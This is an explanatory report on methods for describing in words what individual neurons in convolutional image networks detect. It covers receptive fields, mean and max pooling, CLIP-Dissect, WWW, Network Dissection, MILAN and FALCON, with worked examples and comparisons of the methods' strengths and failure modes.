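# Describing what convolutional neurons detect from whole images and salient regions

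## What a convolutional neuron responds to and what a description should say

A convolutional neural network processes an image through a series of layers, each of which searches its input for many patterns. The network learns these patterns in training, and nobody writes them down, so it comes without a list of what its parts detect. Since 2017 researchers have built automatic procedures to produce such a list. These procedures record which images make one part of the network respond, then describe in a few words what those images have in common, such as "animal ears" or "underwater scenes". The descriptions help people find out what a network has learned, including cues that only happen to accompany the right answer.

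### From a filter to an activation map

The patterns are in filters, which are small blocks of learned weights. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, describe a first-layer filter 5 pixels high and 5 wide. Each pixel of a colour image has a red, green and blue value, so the filter covers a block of 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 numbers. The network multiplies each number by the matching weight, adds up the products and a constant, and in most designs replaces a negative total with zero. The resulting number is high where the block resembles the pattern in the weights.

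The network repeats this calculation with the same weights at regular steps across the image. The length of each step is called the stride. The resulting grid of numbers, one per position, is the filter's activation map. A layer has many filters and so produces a stack of maps, which the next layer takes as its input, much as the first layer took the three colours. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) examines networks whose first layer produces 96 maps of 55 × 55 positions and whose convolutional part ends with 256 maps of 6 × 6.

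Papers differ on what they call a neuron. Olah and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, reserve the word for a single position in a single map and call the whole map a channel. Most work on describing neurons in words uses "neuron" for the whole channel, including Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, and Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*. This report does the same from here on. All positions in a map share one set of weights, so treating each position as a neuron would require 49 descriptions of the same filter for a 7 × 7 map.

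### How much of the image one value depends on

A value in the first layer depends on a few pixels. A value in the second depends on a few first-layer values, each of which depends on a few pixels, and so the region widens. The part of the image that can influence one value is the receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width from the filter widths k and the strides s of the successive layers:

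r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)·s₁ + (k₃ − 1)·s₁·s₂ + …

Two layers of 3 × 3 filters with stride 1 give a field 5 pixels wide, and a third layer makes it 7. Strides do far more, because each one multiplies the contribution of every later layer. In VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, worked with fields of 7, 27, 75, 107 and 139 pixels. ResNet-50, the network that most of the later comparisons use, goes further still: Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, put the field of its last convolutional layer at 427 pixels, on an input image only 224 pixels wide. (Araujo and colleagues get 483 for a slightly different implementation.)

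So any pixel can influence a value near the middle of that last map, but some pixels matter more than others. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, show why with a simple one-dimensional network whose filters are two positions wide, with every weight equal to one. The influence of an input pixel is then the number of routes from that pixel to the output. With four layers, the receptive field contains five pixels, which have 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 routes, so the central pixel has six times as much influence as the outermost ones. As layers are added, this profile approaches a bell curve whose width grows only with the square root of the depth, while the receptive field grows in proportion to the depth.

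Measurements on trained networks show that influence is concentrated at the centre. Zhou and colleagues took the images to which a neuron responded most strongly and made about 5,000 copies of each, covering a different spot in each copy with an 11 × 11 patch of random pixels. If the patch changed the response, the pixels under it had mattered. In their scene network, the early fields were close to their theoretical size, at about 18 pixels rather than 19, but after the fifth layer they averaged 72 pixels rather than 195. Kim and colleagues computed how sensitive the central position of ResNet-50's last layer is to each pixel, and fitted a bell curve with a standard deviation of 62 to 65 pixels. That is narrow compared with the theoretical field of 427 pixels, but not compared with the 224-pixel image. At the middle of the image's edge, 112 pixels from the centre, the curve is still at about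 a fifth of its peak, so the surroundings have some influence.

### From a map to a ranking of images

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run a large collection of images through the network and record the neuron's activation map for each. This collection, called the probing dataset, need not be the network's training data. Bai and colleagues, for instance, combine the validation images of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, with Broden, whose images have labels for individual pixels.

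Ranking images by a neuron's response requires reducing each image's activation map to one number. Spatial pooling does this, usually by taking the map's mean or maximum. The images with the highest pooled values are the neuron's top-activating images, and they provide nearly all the evidence for a description.

The choice between mean and maximum looks like a technicality. Suppose a neuron responds to red, its map has 4 × 4 positions, and the probing dataset holds two pictures, with these invented values:

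| Image | Activation map | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladybird on white paper | one position at 8, fifteen at 0 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Hazy pink sky | all sixteen positions at 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mean pooling ranks the sky first, and maximum pooling ranks the ladybird first. Someone who sees only the top-ranked image will therefore write "pink skies" under mean pooling and "ladybirds" under maximum pooling for the same filter. The mean also depends on how large the object appears. In a closer photograph, where the ladybird fills four positions at 8, its mean rises to 2 and it ranks above the sky under either rule.

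Neither the maximum nor the mean is correct in general. The maximum suits a neuron that responds to one small thing, though a single stray value can lift an unrelated image to the top of the ranking. The mean is less sensitive to stray values but favours whatever covers much of the image. Oikarinen and Weng use the mean, as do Bai and colleagues, who point out that the maximum yields a different set of top images, which also affects published comparisons between methods.

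### Local and global concepts

Bai and colleagues call a concept local if one portion of the image contains it, as with an ear. They call it holistic, or global, if it emerges from the image as a whole, as with an underwater scene.

A neuron whose receptive field covers the whole image may still detect a single object rather than the scene. The standard example is a network that Zhou and colleagues trained only to name scenes, such as bedroom or art gallery, without any labels for objects. They showed paid annotators the 60 images that most strongly activated each neuron, with the active region cut out, and asked for the common theme. A large number of neurons after the fifth layer, with theoretical fields of 195 pixels, detected single objects or regions of a scene. The researchers also removed as many segments as they could from correctly classified bedroom pictures without changing the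 network's answer, and the bed remained in 87% of cases. The network learned to detect beds because they help it recognise bedrooms, and a bed occupies only part of the picture even if the neuron's receptive field covers all of it.

The inference fails in the other direction too. Bai and colleagues report a neuron in layer 1 of a residual network whose crops (rectangles cut out around the active region) show only blue, while its whole images have an aquatic theme. By the formula above, a value at the end of that layer depends on a patch at most 35 pixels wide in ResNet-50, or 43 in ResNet-18, which is too small to hold an underwater scene. Probably, mean pooling gives higher scores to images that are blue from edge to edge, and many such images in the probing dataset show water. "Aquatic" then fairly describes the top-ranked whole images, but blue alone seems enough to activate the filter.

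Another of their neurons, in layer 3, falls between the two because it is active in small regions that are hard to identify without their surroundings. A captioning program given only the crops tends to produce irrelevant text, and the canine theme is clear only from the whole images.

"Global" has a second meaning in *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), which uses "global concept" for a broader category, such as physical exercise rather than weightlifting. A concept that is global in this sense can still appear in only one corner of a photograph.

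### What a description asserts

Labelling a neuron "dog" makes a claim about more than the images that activate it most. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat a description as an approximation, in words, of the function that takes an image and returns the neuron's activation. From a good description, a reader can tell which images produce a high activation and which do not.

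One example uses six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active only on the first three, so "pet" is the only one of the descriptions "pet", "animal" and "dog" that fits all six results. "Animal" seems correct if you look only at the pictures that activate the neuron, but it wrongly predicts a response to the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. "Dog" is too narrow because it doesn't explain the response to the cat.

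How well a phrase can describe a neuron depends on the neuron. When Rafegas and colleagues sorted images by activation, some neurons responded strongly to only a few images, while others stayed active on almost all of them. The top images are a poor guide to what the second kind responds to. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) screen out such neurons before describing any. They divide the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations by the median and keep the neuron only if the ratio is high enough. They argue that describing a neuron without a clear preference presents noise as a function. Polysemantic neurons, which respond strongly to several unrelated things, are hard to describe for a different reason, because one short phrase has to cover all of those things.

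People easily confuse this kind of statement with two others. The first concerns a single prediction. Ji and colleagues explain that saliency maps and Grad-CAM use gradients to highlight the regions of one image that mattered most for the network's prediction. Such a map might show that the network relied on the animal's head to classify one photograph, but it does not show what any one neuron detects across thousands of photographs.

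Oikarinen and colleagues separate the step from image to activation, which most descriptions address, from the step from activation to the network's output. Bai and colleagues described the neurons in layer 4 of a ResNet-50 that sorts satellite images into ten types of land cover, and gave 41.65% of them labels related to fishing. Removing all of these neurons left the accuracy at 95.26%, unchanged in every class, while removing the 29.74% with labels for pink or purple cut it to 24.33%. The fishing labels could still be correct, because the probing dataset also included ordinary photographs, and the neurons may well respond to fishing scenes that never appear in the classifier's actual task. But nobody could have told from the labels alone which group could be removed without reducing accuracy.

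### The models that supply the words

The procedures in the following sections take most of their vocabulary from other trained models. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder that turn their inputs into vectors in a shared space. As Oikarinen and Weng describe it, training uses batches of images paired with texts, and it moves the vectors of matching pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. After training, the cosine similarity between an image's vector and any phrase's vector, which measures how closely they point in the same direction, indicates how well the phrase fits the image.

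A captioning model writes a sentence about an image, so nobody has to supply phrases beforehand. Bai and colleagues use one named BLIP. It captions the whole image without any information about the neuron, so a caption may describe something the neuron doesn't respond to.

Given a list of captions and an instruction, a large language model can propose what most of the captions have in common. Bai and colleagues use GPT-3.5 Turbo for this. Zaigrajew and colleagues use the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B to suggest new concepts based on how earlier ones scored.

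Text-to-image models, such as Stable Diffusion, generate images from a phrase. A researcher can use one to turn a proposed description of a neuron into images, feed them to the network, and check whether the neuron responds.

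## Descriptions drawn from whole images

The simplest way to describe a neuron is to take the whole images that activate it most and find the words that fit them best. CLIP can compare the images with the words without needing labelled images. CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng) picks one entry from a list of words, while WWW (Ahn, Kim and Kim, 2024) can pick several.

CLIP takes square inputs, so a "whole" image may lose its edges before CLIP processes it. The code that Oikarinen and Weng released includes CLIP's standard preparation, which resizes each image and crops it to the central square. Sannomiya and Hotta (2025), in *Accuracy Improvement of Neuron Concept Discovery Using CLIP with Grad-CAM-Based Attention Regions*, describe the same centre-cropping in WWW and object that the square often includes background unrelated to the image's class. The crop is the same wherever in the image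 the neuron was active.

### CLIP-Dissect step by step

The method needs a network, a probing dataset of N images and a list of M words. The images need no labels, and the list is a text file that anyone can edit. By default, it holds the 20,000 most common English words.

First, CLIP computes the similarity between every image and every word. These similarities form a matrix P, with one row for each of the N images and one column for each of the M words. P does not depend on the network under study.

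Next, the same images go through that network, and neuron k's pooled activations form a list of N numbers, written q_k.

The last step compares q_k with each column of P. Like q_k, each column is a list of N numbers, one per image, which measure how well a particular word fits each image. The word whose column best matches the neuron's activations becomes the label.

The method's accuracy depends heavily on how it measures that match. Cosine similarity between the two lists performs poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng compared several measures on the output neurons of a ResNet-50, where the right answer is the name of the class that each neuron was trained to recognise. They used the 1,000 ImageNet class names as the word list and ImageNet's validation images as the probing dataset. The method found the right name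 for 15.9% of the neurons with cosine similarity and 95% with soft-WPMI, their own measure.

### The soft-WPMI score

The name stands for soft weighted pointwise mutual information. A word scores well if it is probable for this neuron's top images and less probable for those of other neurons in the layer. For a word t and a neuron k, the score is

score(t, k) = Σₓ log[1 + m_k(x)·(p(t|x) − 1)] − λ·log p(t)

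where the sum runs over the images x in the probing dataset.

The term p(t|x) is the probability of the word given the image. The method computes it by multiplying the image's row of P by a constant (10 in the published settings) and applying a softmax, which turns the row into positive numbers that add up to one. A higher probability for one word therefore leaves less for the others.

The term m_k(x) is the probability that image x is an example of what the neuron detects. An earlier version, WPMI, counted the top 28 images fully and ignored the rest, but the right number of images isn't known in advance and may differ between neurons. Soft-WPMI therefore sets m_k(x) to 0.998 for the top image, lowers it steadily to 0.97 for the hundredth, and sets it to zero for all others. An image with m_k(x) = 0 has no effect, because the bracket equals 1 and its logarithm is zero. If m_k(x) is one,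 the bracket equals p(t|x).

The small drop in m from 0.998 to 0.97 greatly reduces an image's influence on the label. With 20,000 candidate words, a typical word has a probability of about 0.00005 for any one image. The bracket is then about 0.002 for the top image and 0.03 for the hundredth, almost entirely from 1 − m. If the word's probability doubles, the logarithm rises by about 0.024 for the top image but only 0.0016 for the hundredth, so the top image has about fifteen times as much influence.

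The last term, p(t), measures how well the word suits the layer in general. The method multiplies the brackets together for each neuron j in the layer and averages the results over all |C| neurons:

p(t) = (1/|C|)·Σⱼ Πₓ [1 + mⱼ(x)·(p(t|x) − 1)]

Subtracting the logarithm of this average penalises words that would fit almost any neuron. The constant λ, which is 1 in the published settings, controls the strength of the penalty. As a side effect, the penalty makes a neuron's label depend partly on the other neurons in its layer.

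Because the fit between word and image is a matter of degree, the best-fitting word may not name anything in the pictures. Oikarinen and Weng used CIFAR-100, a collection of small images without any dogs or birds, as the probing dataset. CLIP-Dissect still labeled 46 of 118 dog output neurons with the correct breed and 22 of 59 bird output neurons with the correct species, and it identified heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This is useful when the probing dataset has gaps, but someone who checks a label against the top images may find nothing that matches it.

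### WWW: a template and a threshold

WWW uses a simpler score. It takes the 40 images that most strongly activate the neuron and averages their CLIP similarity to each word, which it places in a phrase such as "a photo of a cat". Any photograph resembles the words "a photo of" to some degree, so the method subtracts the similarity of the empty template:

s(t) = (1/n)·Σₓ [cos(x, t) − cos(x, template)]

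It then keeps every word whose score exceeds a fraction α of the best score. Ahn and colleagues set α to 0.95, so a neuron can receive two or three words if they fit almost equally well.

The subtracted amount is the same for every word, so it makes the threshold stricter without changing the words' order. Suppose two words have average similarities of 0.30 and 0.29, and the empty template has 0.20. Without the subtraction, the cut-off is 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 and both words pass. With it, the scores become 0.10 and 0.09, the cut-off is 0.095, and only the first word passes. The subtraction raised the F1-score from 0.336 to 0.420 on the output neurons of a ResNet-50, with about 80,000 nouns to choose from. The F1-score is higher when more of the right words are found and fewer wrong ones are added.

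With the same 80,000 nouns, WWW found the exact class name for 64.5% of the output neurons and CLIP-Dissect for 45.6%, though WWW had the advantage that it could give several words. CLIP-Dissect did better on a network trained to recognise scenes, with 72.3% against 66.0%, when the word list was the names of the 365 scene categories. WWW also isn't purely a whole-image method, since it repeats the procedure on crops, with α at 0.90, to find what Ahn and colleagues call minor concepts.

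They also varied the number of images. A single image gave poor results because, they explain, it contains dozens of things unrelated to the neuron. Averaging over many images helps because many of those things change from one image to the next, though some stay the same.

### A carton neuron with the label "cat"

Suppose a neuron detects cardboard cartons, and the probing dataset has only four images. In both pictures that contain a carton, a cat is sitting in it. The similarities to the two available words are invented, but of a plausible size:

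| Image | Pooled activation | Similarity to "cat" | Similarity to "carton" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitten in a carton | 6 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Cat in a carton | 5 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Cat on a sofa | 0 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The first two images activate the neuron most. Their average similarity is 0.285 to "cat" and 0.255 to "carton". If their similarity to the empty template is 0.20, WWW subtracts this to get scores of 0.085 for "cat" and 0.055 for "carton". The cut-off is 0.081, so WWW labels the neuron "cat" and leaves out "carton".

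CLIP-Dissect makes the same mistake if the two images count fully and the two words are equally common in the layer. The softmax gives "cat" probabilities of 0.60 and 0.55, and "carton" 0.40 and 0.45. The products are 0.33 for "cat" and 0.18 for "carton". The penalty for common words would reverse the result if "cat" were more than 1.8 times as probable as "carton" across the layer, but only by luck, since the penalty is unrelated to what the neuron responds to in these pictures.

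The activation maps would show that the neuron detects the carton, because they are high over the cardboard and zero over the fur, but pooling has already discarded that information. The third row of the table also points to the carton, since the neuron is inactive for a cat without one. WWW uses only the top images, and soft-WPMI gives the sofa picture no weight. The plain cosine comparison gets this case right, with 0.83 for "carton" and 0.77 for "cat", because it uses all four rows, even though it did so badly on the output neurons. Contrastive methods deliberately use such inactive images.

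### When the rest of the picture helps

The surroundings that mislead here are sometimes needed to identify what a neuron detects. A neuron may respond to a patch that nobody could identify on its own, or to a scene that no single patch contains. In the later layers of a ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect produced labels such as "graduating" and "nursery", which describe situations made up of many objects. A crop of one mortarboard or one cot would show only part of the situation.

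Whole images also have practical advantages. CLIP-Dissect needs only one number per image from each neuron, so it works even on neurons that have no activation map, such as those in the output layer. The matrix P depends only on the images and words, so the method can calculate it once and reuse it for any neuron in any layer or network. This reuse largely explains why CLIP-Dissect can describe five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes. Crops differ between neurons, so CLIP would have to encode each neuron's crops separately.

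However, using whole images discards the location of a neuron's activation, which Oikarinen and Weng call their method's main limitation. The resulting errors are most obvious in early layers, where a neuron's receptive field is much smaller than the image. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, CLIP-Dissect gave the label "underwater" to a neuron that probably detects blue, and "zebra" to one that probably detects stripes. Its label for a third neuron missed that the neuron responds to white backgrounds. These results used maximum pooling, so such errors cannot come only from mean pooling's preference for images that are blue throughout. Human annotators also wrote "underwater" for the first neuron.

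Using whole images does not always lead to this error. CLIP-Dissect correctly named the colours that several other first-layer neurons detect. Ahn and colleagues show a neuron from one of the first two layers of a ResNet-50 that CLIP-Dissect labels "field mustard", a plant with yellow flowers, and WWW labels "greenish yellow". The colour is a much more believable label for a filter that covers only a small patch of the image. Both methods compare whole images with words and have no information about the size of the patch, so the difference must come from how they score the words.

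For a late-layer neuron, the same loss often does little harm. CLIP-Dissect labels neuron 1787 in layer 4 of the same network "arabian camel", and WWW labels it "camelus, camel". The error is less likely in this later layer because the neuron's receptive field is large enough to take in the whole animal, and a camel usually dominates its photograph. The carton problem remains, though, because if most of the top images showed camels in deserts, neither method could tell a camel neuron from a sand neuron.

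In a crowdsourced study, Oikarinen and Weng showed people a neuron's ten top-activating images and asked how far they agreed with the neuron's description, on a scale from 1 to 5. For ResNet-50, the first layer scored highest, at 3.90, compared with 3.38 for layer 3 and 3.50 for layer 4. Random words averaged 2.61. This seems to contradict the idea that descriptions are least accurate for early layers. But the raters judged whether the words fitted the images, so "underwater" would score well for ten pictures of the sea even if the neuron responds only to blue. The study therefore cannot detect the error that whole-image methods are most likely to make.

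Comparisons with a method that uses crops are mixed for late layers. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested CLIP-Dissect against that method, Bai and colleagues' Describe-and-Dissect, on neurons near the output of several networks. Their first measure, AUC, is the probability that a picture generated from the description activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen photograph does. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.87 and Describe-and-Dissect 0.85. On a ResNet-18, they scored 0.90 and 0.77. Zaigrajew and colleagues blame the crops, which they say often mislead the captioning model and lead to vague descriptions such as "various perched creatures". They even question whether cropping is worthwhile in early layers.

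Their second measure instead favors Describe-and-Dissect, the method with crops. It correlates the neuron's activation on each image of a large dataset with how well the description fits that image, as scored by an image–text model similar to CLIP. On the ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.066 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.033 for CLIP-Dissect, both of which are weak. Neither result isolates the effect of cropping, because CLIP-Dissect also chooses its words from a fixed list while Describe-and-Dissect writes its own. The blue neuron labeled "underwater" is a good reason to keep using crops in early layers.

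### The starting point for later methods

Later methods that build on CLIP-Dissect and WWW still compare images with words but change which images they use. Sannomiya and Hotta keep WWW's template and threshold but replace the centre crop with a Grad-CAM crop. Ji and colleagues borrow CLIP-Dissect's idea of a fixed word list and apply it to groups of similar crops, so one neuron can receive several descriptions.

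CLIP-Dissect and WWW still serve as baselines in 2026. Across the six combinations of network and training data that Zaigrajew and colleagues tested, CLIP-Dissect's average AUC was 0.84, second only to their own method's 0.95. Ji and colleagues generated pictures from each description and counted how many pushed the neuron into the top 1% of its usual activations. In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, with a list of 3,000 common words, the rate was 58% for CLIP-Dissect, 50% for WWW and 86% for their own method. However, their method discards descriptions that score below its initial average, and the 86% covers only those that remain. Without this step, the rate was 73%, which is a fairer comparison with the older methods but still excludes neurons without a clear preference.

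## Descriptions drawn from the region where the neuron is active

CLIP-Dissect and WWW's main procedure ignore where in the image the neuron responded. Other methods use the activation map to decide which part of the image to describe. For the carton neuron, they would describe the cardboard rather than the whole picture, which also contains a cat.

### Overlap with labelled pixels

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, was the first method to describe individual neurons automatically. Zhou and colleagues had paid people to look at every neuron's top images, whereas Network Dissection needs human work only once, on its probing dataset, Broden. For each concept in each image, Broden includes a binary label map that marks the pixels belonging to the concept.

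The method turns the neuron's activation map into a map of the same kind. A late layer's map may have only 7 × 7 positions, so the method first enlarges it to the size of the image. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses the usual method, bilinear interpolation, which adds intermediate values between neighbouring ones. Pixels whose values reach a high threshold then count as active.

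The score for a concept is the intersection over union, or IoU. This is the number of pixels that are both active and labelled with the concept, divided by the number that are active, labelled or both. Here is the kitten in its carton again, shrunk to 16 pixels, with an invented label and activation for each:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | wall, 0 | cat, 0 | cat, 0 | wall, 0 |
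| Row 2 | carton, 2 | cat, 4 | cat, 3 | carton, 1 |
| Row 3 | carton, 5 | carton, 6 | carton, 6 | carton, 5 |
| Row 4 | carton, 4 | carton, 5 | carton, 5 | carton, 3 |

With a threshold of 4, eight pixels are active, of which seven show carton and one shows cat. The picture has ten carton pixels, so the union for "carton" is 8 + 10 − 7 = 11 and the IoU is 7/11 = 0.64. For "cat", the union is 8 + 4 − 1 = 11 and the IoU is 1/11 = 0.09. Measuring overlap therefore gives the correct label, "carton", from a single picture, whereas both whole-image methods gave "cat".

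Real scores are much lower because they cover the whole dataset. The method sums the intersections and the unions over all images, then divides the first total by the second, so cartons add to the union even when the neuron stays below its threshold. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 carton pixels and the neuron is active on 100 pixels, 60 of them carton. The IoU is then 60/1,040 = 0.058. Even if all 100 active pixels were carton, the IoU would be only 0.10.

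This explains why Network Dissection's cut-off is as low as 0.04. A concept has to score above that to become the neuron's label, and a neuron for which no concept does so gets no label at all. (Bai and colleagues, who report the cut-off, write the score as a sum of one ratio per image. Such a sum grows with the number of images and can exceed 1, so a fixed cut-off only makes sense for the single ratio that La Rosa and Gilpin give.)

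The examples on the project's website at MIT CSAIL include four neurons from the fifth convolutional layer of a scene classifier, labeled "heads", "castles", "lamps" and "stairways". The network had not been trained to label heads or lamps, which fits what Zhou and colleagues' annotators had found by eye.

The method's weakness is that it can only describe neurons with concepts people have already labelled in the images. No neuron can receive the label "splashes of water" unless someone has labelled the pixels of splashing water, and adding a concept means going through the images again to label it.

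### Letting a segmentation model draw the labels

A single label also poorly describes a neuron that is active over both white cats and dogs of any colour. In 2020 Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas extended Network Dissection to logical formulas, called compositional explanations, such as ((cat AND white) OR dog). AND keeps the pixels that carry both labels, OR merges two regions, and AND NOT removes one region from another. The description is the formula whose region has the highest IoU with the active pixels. This method requires even more labels, since someone has to mark colours and parts as well as objects.

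La Rosa and Gilpin mark the concepts in each image with an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which takes an image and any list of phrases and assigns each pixel the phrase that fits it best. Their main experiments use a model called CAT-Seg. The user can split the list into groups, such as objects, parts and colours. The model labels the image once per group, so the same pixel can be "wing" in one and "red" in another. A search then builds formulas of up to three concepts, keeping the five best at each step. The search runs separately for five ranges of activation, from the weakest to the strongest.

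La Rosa and Gilpin tested whether explanations get worse without human labels. They compared a model's labels with human ones for the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, using ADE20K, a dataset that people had already labelled pixel by pixel. In the strongest activation range, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's labels and 0.070 with the human ones. The explanations were no worse by this measure, but the higher IoU does not mean the model's labels are more correct, since two neural networks might place object boundaries similarly.

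The explanations differed more than the scores. In the strongest range, the two versions shared only 56% of their concepts. Some differences hardly matter, as when one version has "CD player" and the other "video player" for what is probably the same kind of box. Others are mistakes, such as when the segmentation model labeled upright tanks as arcade machines.

The method is more useful where suitable human labels don't exist. La Rosa and Gilpin studied a ResNet-50 that identifies bird species and gave an open-vocabulary segmentation model a list of species, colours and body parts. The average IoU in the strongest range was 0.077. Using human labels from ADE20K, whose pictures show mostly rooms and streets, gave 0.052 and assigned concepts such as "pool table" and "car" to neurons of a bird classifier. A segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary gave 0.029, because its vocabulary included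 "bird" but not the species. When 100 people rated how relevant the concepts were to the task, from 1 to 5, the open vocabulary averaged 4.30, the fixed one 2.59 and the ADE20K labels 1.51. The fixed vocabulary scored higher than the open one, 3.83 against 3.32, on whether the concepts appeared in the active regions at all, since every picture shows a bird.

The explanations can only include concepts that someone has put on the list. One neuron in the scene network was first described with a string of near-synonyms for "brand name", and shop concepts appeared in its explanation only after the researchers looked at its images and added those concepts to the list. The segmentation models also handle patterns poorly, although early layers often detect them, and the experiments cover only last convolutional layers. A filter that responds to stripes may therefore still need human labels or a different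 method.

### MILAN's captions for highlighted regions

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduces MILAN, a method that writes its own phrases instead of choosing them from a list. Some are phrases that a list would be unlikely to include, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects".

MILAN represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, each with a mask marking where the activation exceeds the neuron's 99th percentile. Hernandez and colleagues showed these masked images for about 20,000 neurons from seven networks to paid annotators, three for each neuron. The annotators summarised everything inside a neuron's highlighted regions in one sentence, such as "long, thin objects" or "the edge of two round things next to each other". The researchers needed new descriptions because existing captions each describe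 the scene in a single picture.

A captioning model was trained on the 60,000 sentences. It passes each of the 15 images through a ResNet-101 and collects activation maps from five depths. At each depth, it shrinks the image's mask to the size of the maps, multiplies the maps by the mask and sums the result, so positions outside the mask contribute nothing. This turns each image into one list of numbers. The part of the model that writes the text uses all 15 lists and can weight them differently for each word.

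The mask hides positions in the encoder's feature maps and leaves the image's pixels unchanged. In late layers, the positions it leaves visible have large receptive fields, so they still carry some information about the surroundings. Hernandez and colleagues intended this because they wanted the captioner to direct "most (but not exclusive)" attention to the active region. In one of their examples, a neuron in a scene classifier is active on patches of grass near animals, but not on grass with no animals nearby. Blacking out everything except the active patch would remove the animals and leave only grass.

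Like CLIP-Dissect, MILAN penalises text that would fit almost any neuron, such as "animals". It takes the 50 most promising phrases that the captioner produces and ranks them again by weighted pointwise mutual information:

wpmi(d) = log p(d|E) − λ·log p(d)

Here p(d|E) is the probability that a person would describe these regions E with the phrase d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any neuron. A second model, trained only on the text of the annotations, estimates p(d). CLIP-Dissect's soft-WPMI uses equivalent probabilities computed with CLIP from whole images.

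Suppose the captioner gives "animals" a probability of 0.10 and "dog noses" 0.08 for a particular neuron, while their probabilities regardless of neuron are 0.05 and 0.001. With λ at 0.2, the value used in the experiments, "animals" scores −2.30 + 0.60 = −1.70 and "dog noses" scores −2.53 + 1.38 = −1.14, so the more specific phrase is chosen. Because "dog noses" is 50 times rarer overall, it scores higher as long as the captioner makes "animals" less than 50 to the power of 0.2, or about 2.2, times as likely. With λ at 1, that limit would rise to 50. That much weight on rarity also lowers the scores of everyday words like "the" and makes the sentences clumsy.

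The second ranking helps, judging by a ResNet-152 whose neurons Hernandez and colleagues kept out of the training data. It raised the similarity to the human descriptions from 0.27 to 0.35 on BERTScore, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning. Network Dissection reached 0.25. (How far these human descriptions can serve as a yardstick is disputed.)

A better reason to take the descriptions seriously is that researchers used them to improve a network's accuracy. Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ten classes and wrote the correct class name in the top-left corner of half the training pictures. In the test pictures the name was random and usually wrong, and the network's accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on data without misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. Deleting 13 of these neurons raised accuracy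 by 4.9 percentage points. The gain was 3.1 points when the researchers used no misleading pictures to decide how many to delete. Deleting neurons chosen without the descriptions raised accuracy by less than one point. A whole-image description is likely to miss writing in a corner, because the object in the middle fits the picture much better.

MILAN's mistakes come mostly from the captioner. It described a neuron that is active on brass instruments, among other things, as "noodle dishes". For sea life it gave only the vague description "similar color patterns". In one case it described the context instead of the highlighted region, producing "athletes" when the region showed the crowd. Bai and colleagues regard the small training set as the method's main limitation and expect the descriptions to get worse as networks and images differ more from it.

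### Cropping in FALCON

Using CLIP avoids the need to train a captioner, since CLIP already recognizes far more things than 60,000 sentences could describe. But CLIP takes an ordinary image as input, so the active region has to be turned into one. FALCON, the method in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023), does this by cutting the region out of the image.

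They mainly study a network's final features. Each feature is a single number per image, so they first need to find which part of the image produces it. They use Grad-CAM, which works backwards from any number the network computes. It measures how much that number would rise if the value at each position in a convolutional layer's maps rose slightly, and averages this over each map's positions to get one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero, which leaves a heat map of the evidence for that number.

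In a ResNet, each final feature is the mean of one activation map in the last convolutional layer. Only that map affects the feature, and all positions in it have an equal effect. If Grad-CAM uses this layer, the heat map is therefore the feature's activation map multiplied by a constant. FALCON keeps the part of the heat map above a threshold and crops the image to it.

CLIP then compares each crop with the captions in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images with text from the web, and returns the five captions that fit best. FALCON breaks the captions into words, takes each word's highest similarity in each image, and averages these over the images to score the word. A word that appears in the captions of only half the crops, with a similarity of 0.32 each time, scores 0.16. For a neuron that responds to komondors, a breed of dog with a corded white coat, the highest scores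 were 0.37 for "white", 0.30 for "dog" and 0.29 for "shaggy". FALCON discards "white" and "dog" after a comparison with similar images that do not activate the neuron.

This works only for neurons with enough clear examples. Kalibhat and colleagues require more than ten images with an activation at least 16 standard deviations above the average for the network's final features. In a ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, a way of learning from images without labels, 22% of the features meet this requirement, compared with 0.68% (about 14 of 2,048) in an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on labelled images. Kalibhat and colleagues recover more features by describing them in groups. FALCON's published code has the same restriction, so *CoSy*, a 2024 evaluation of neuron descriptions, could apply the method only to layers 2 to 4 of a ResNet-18.

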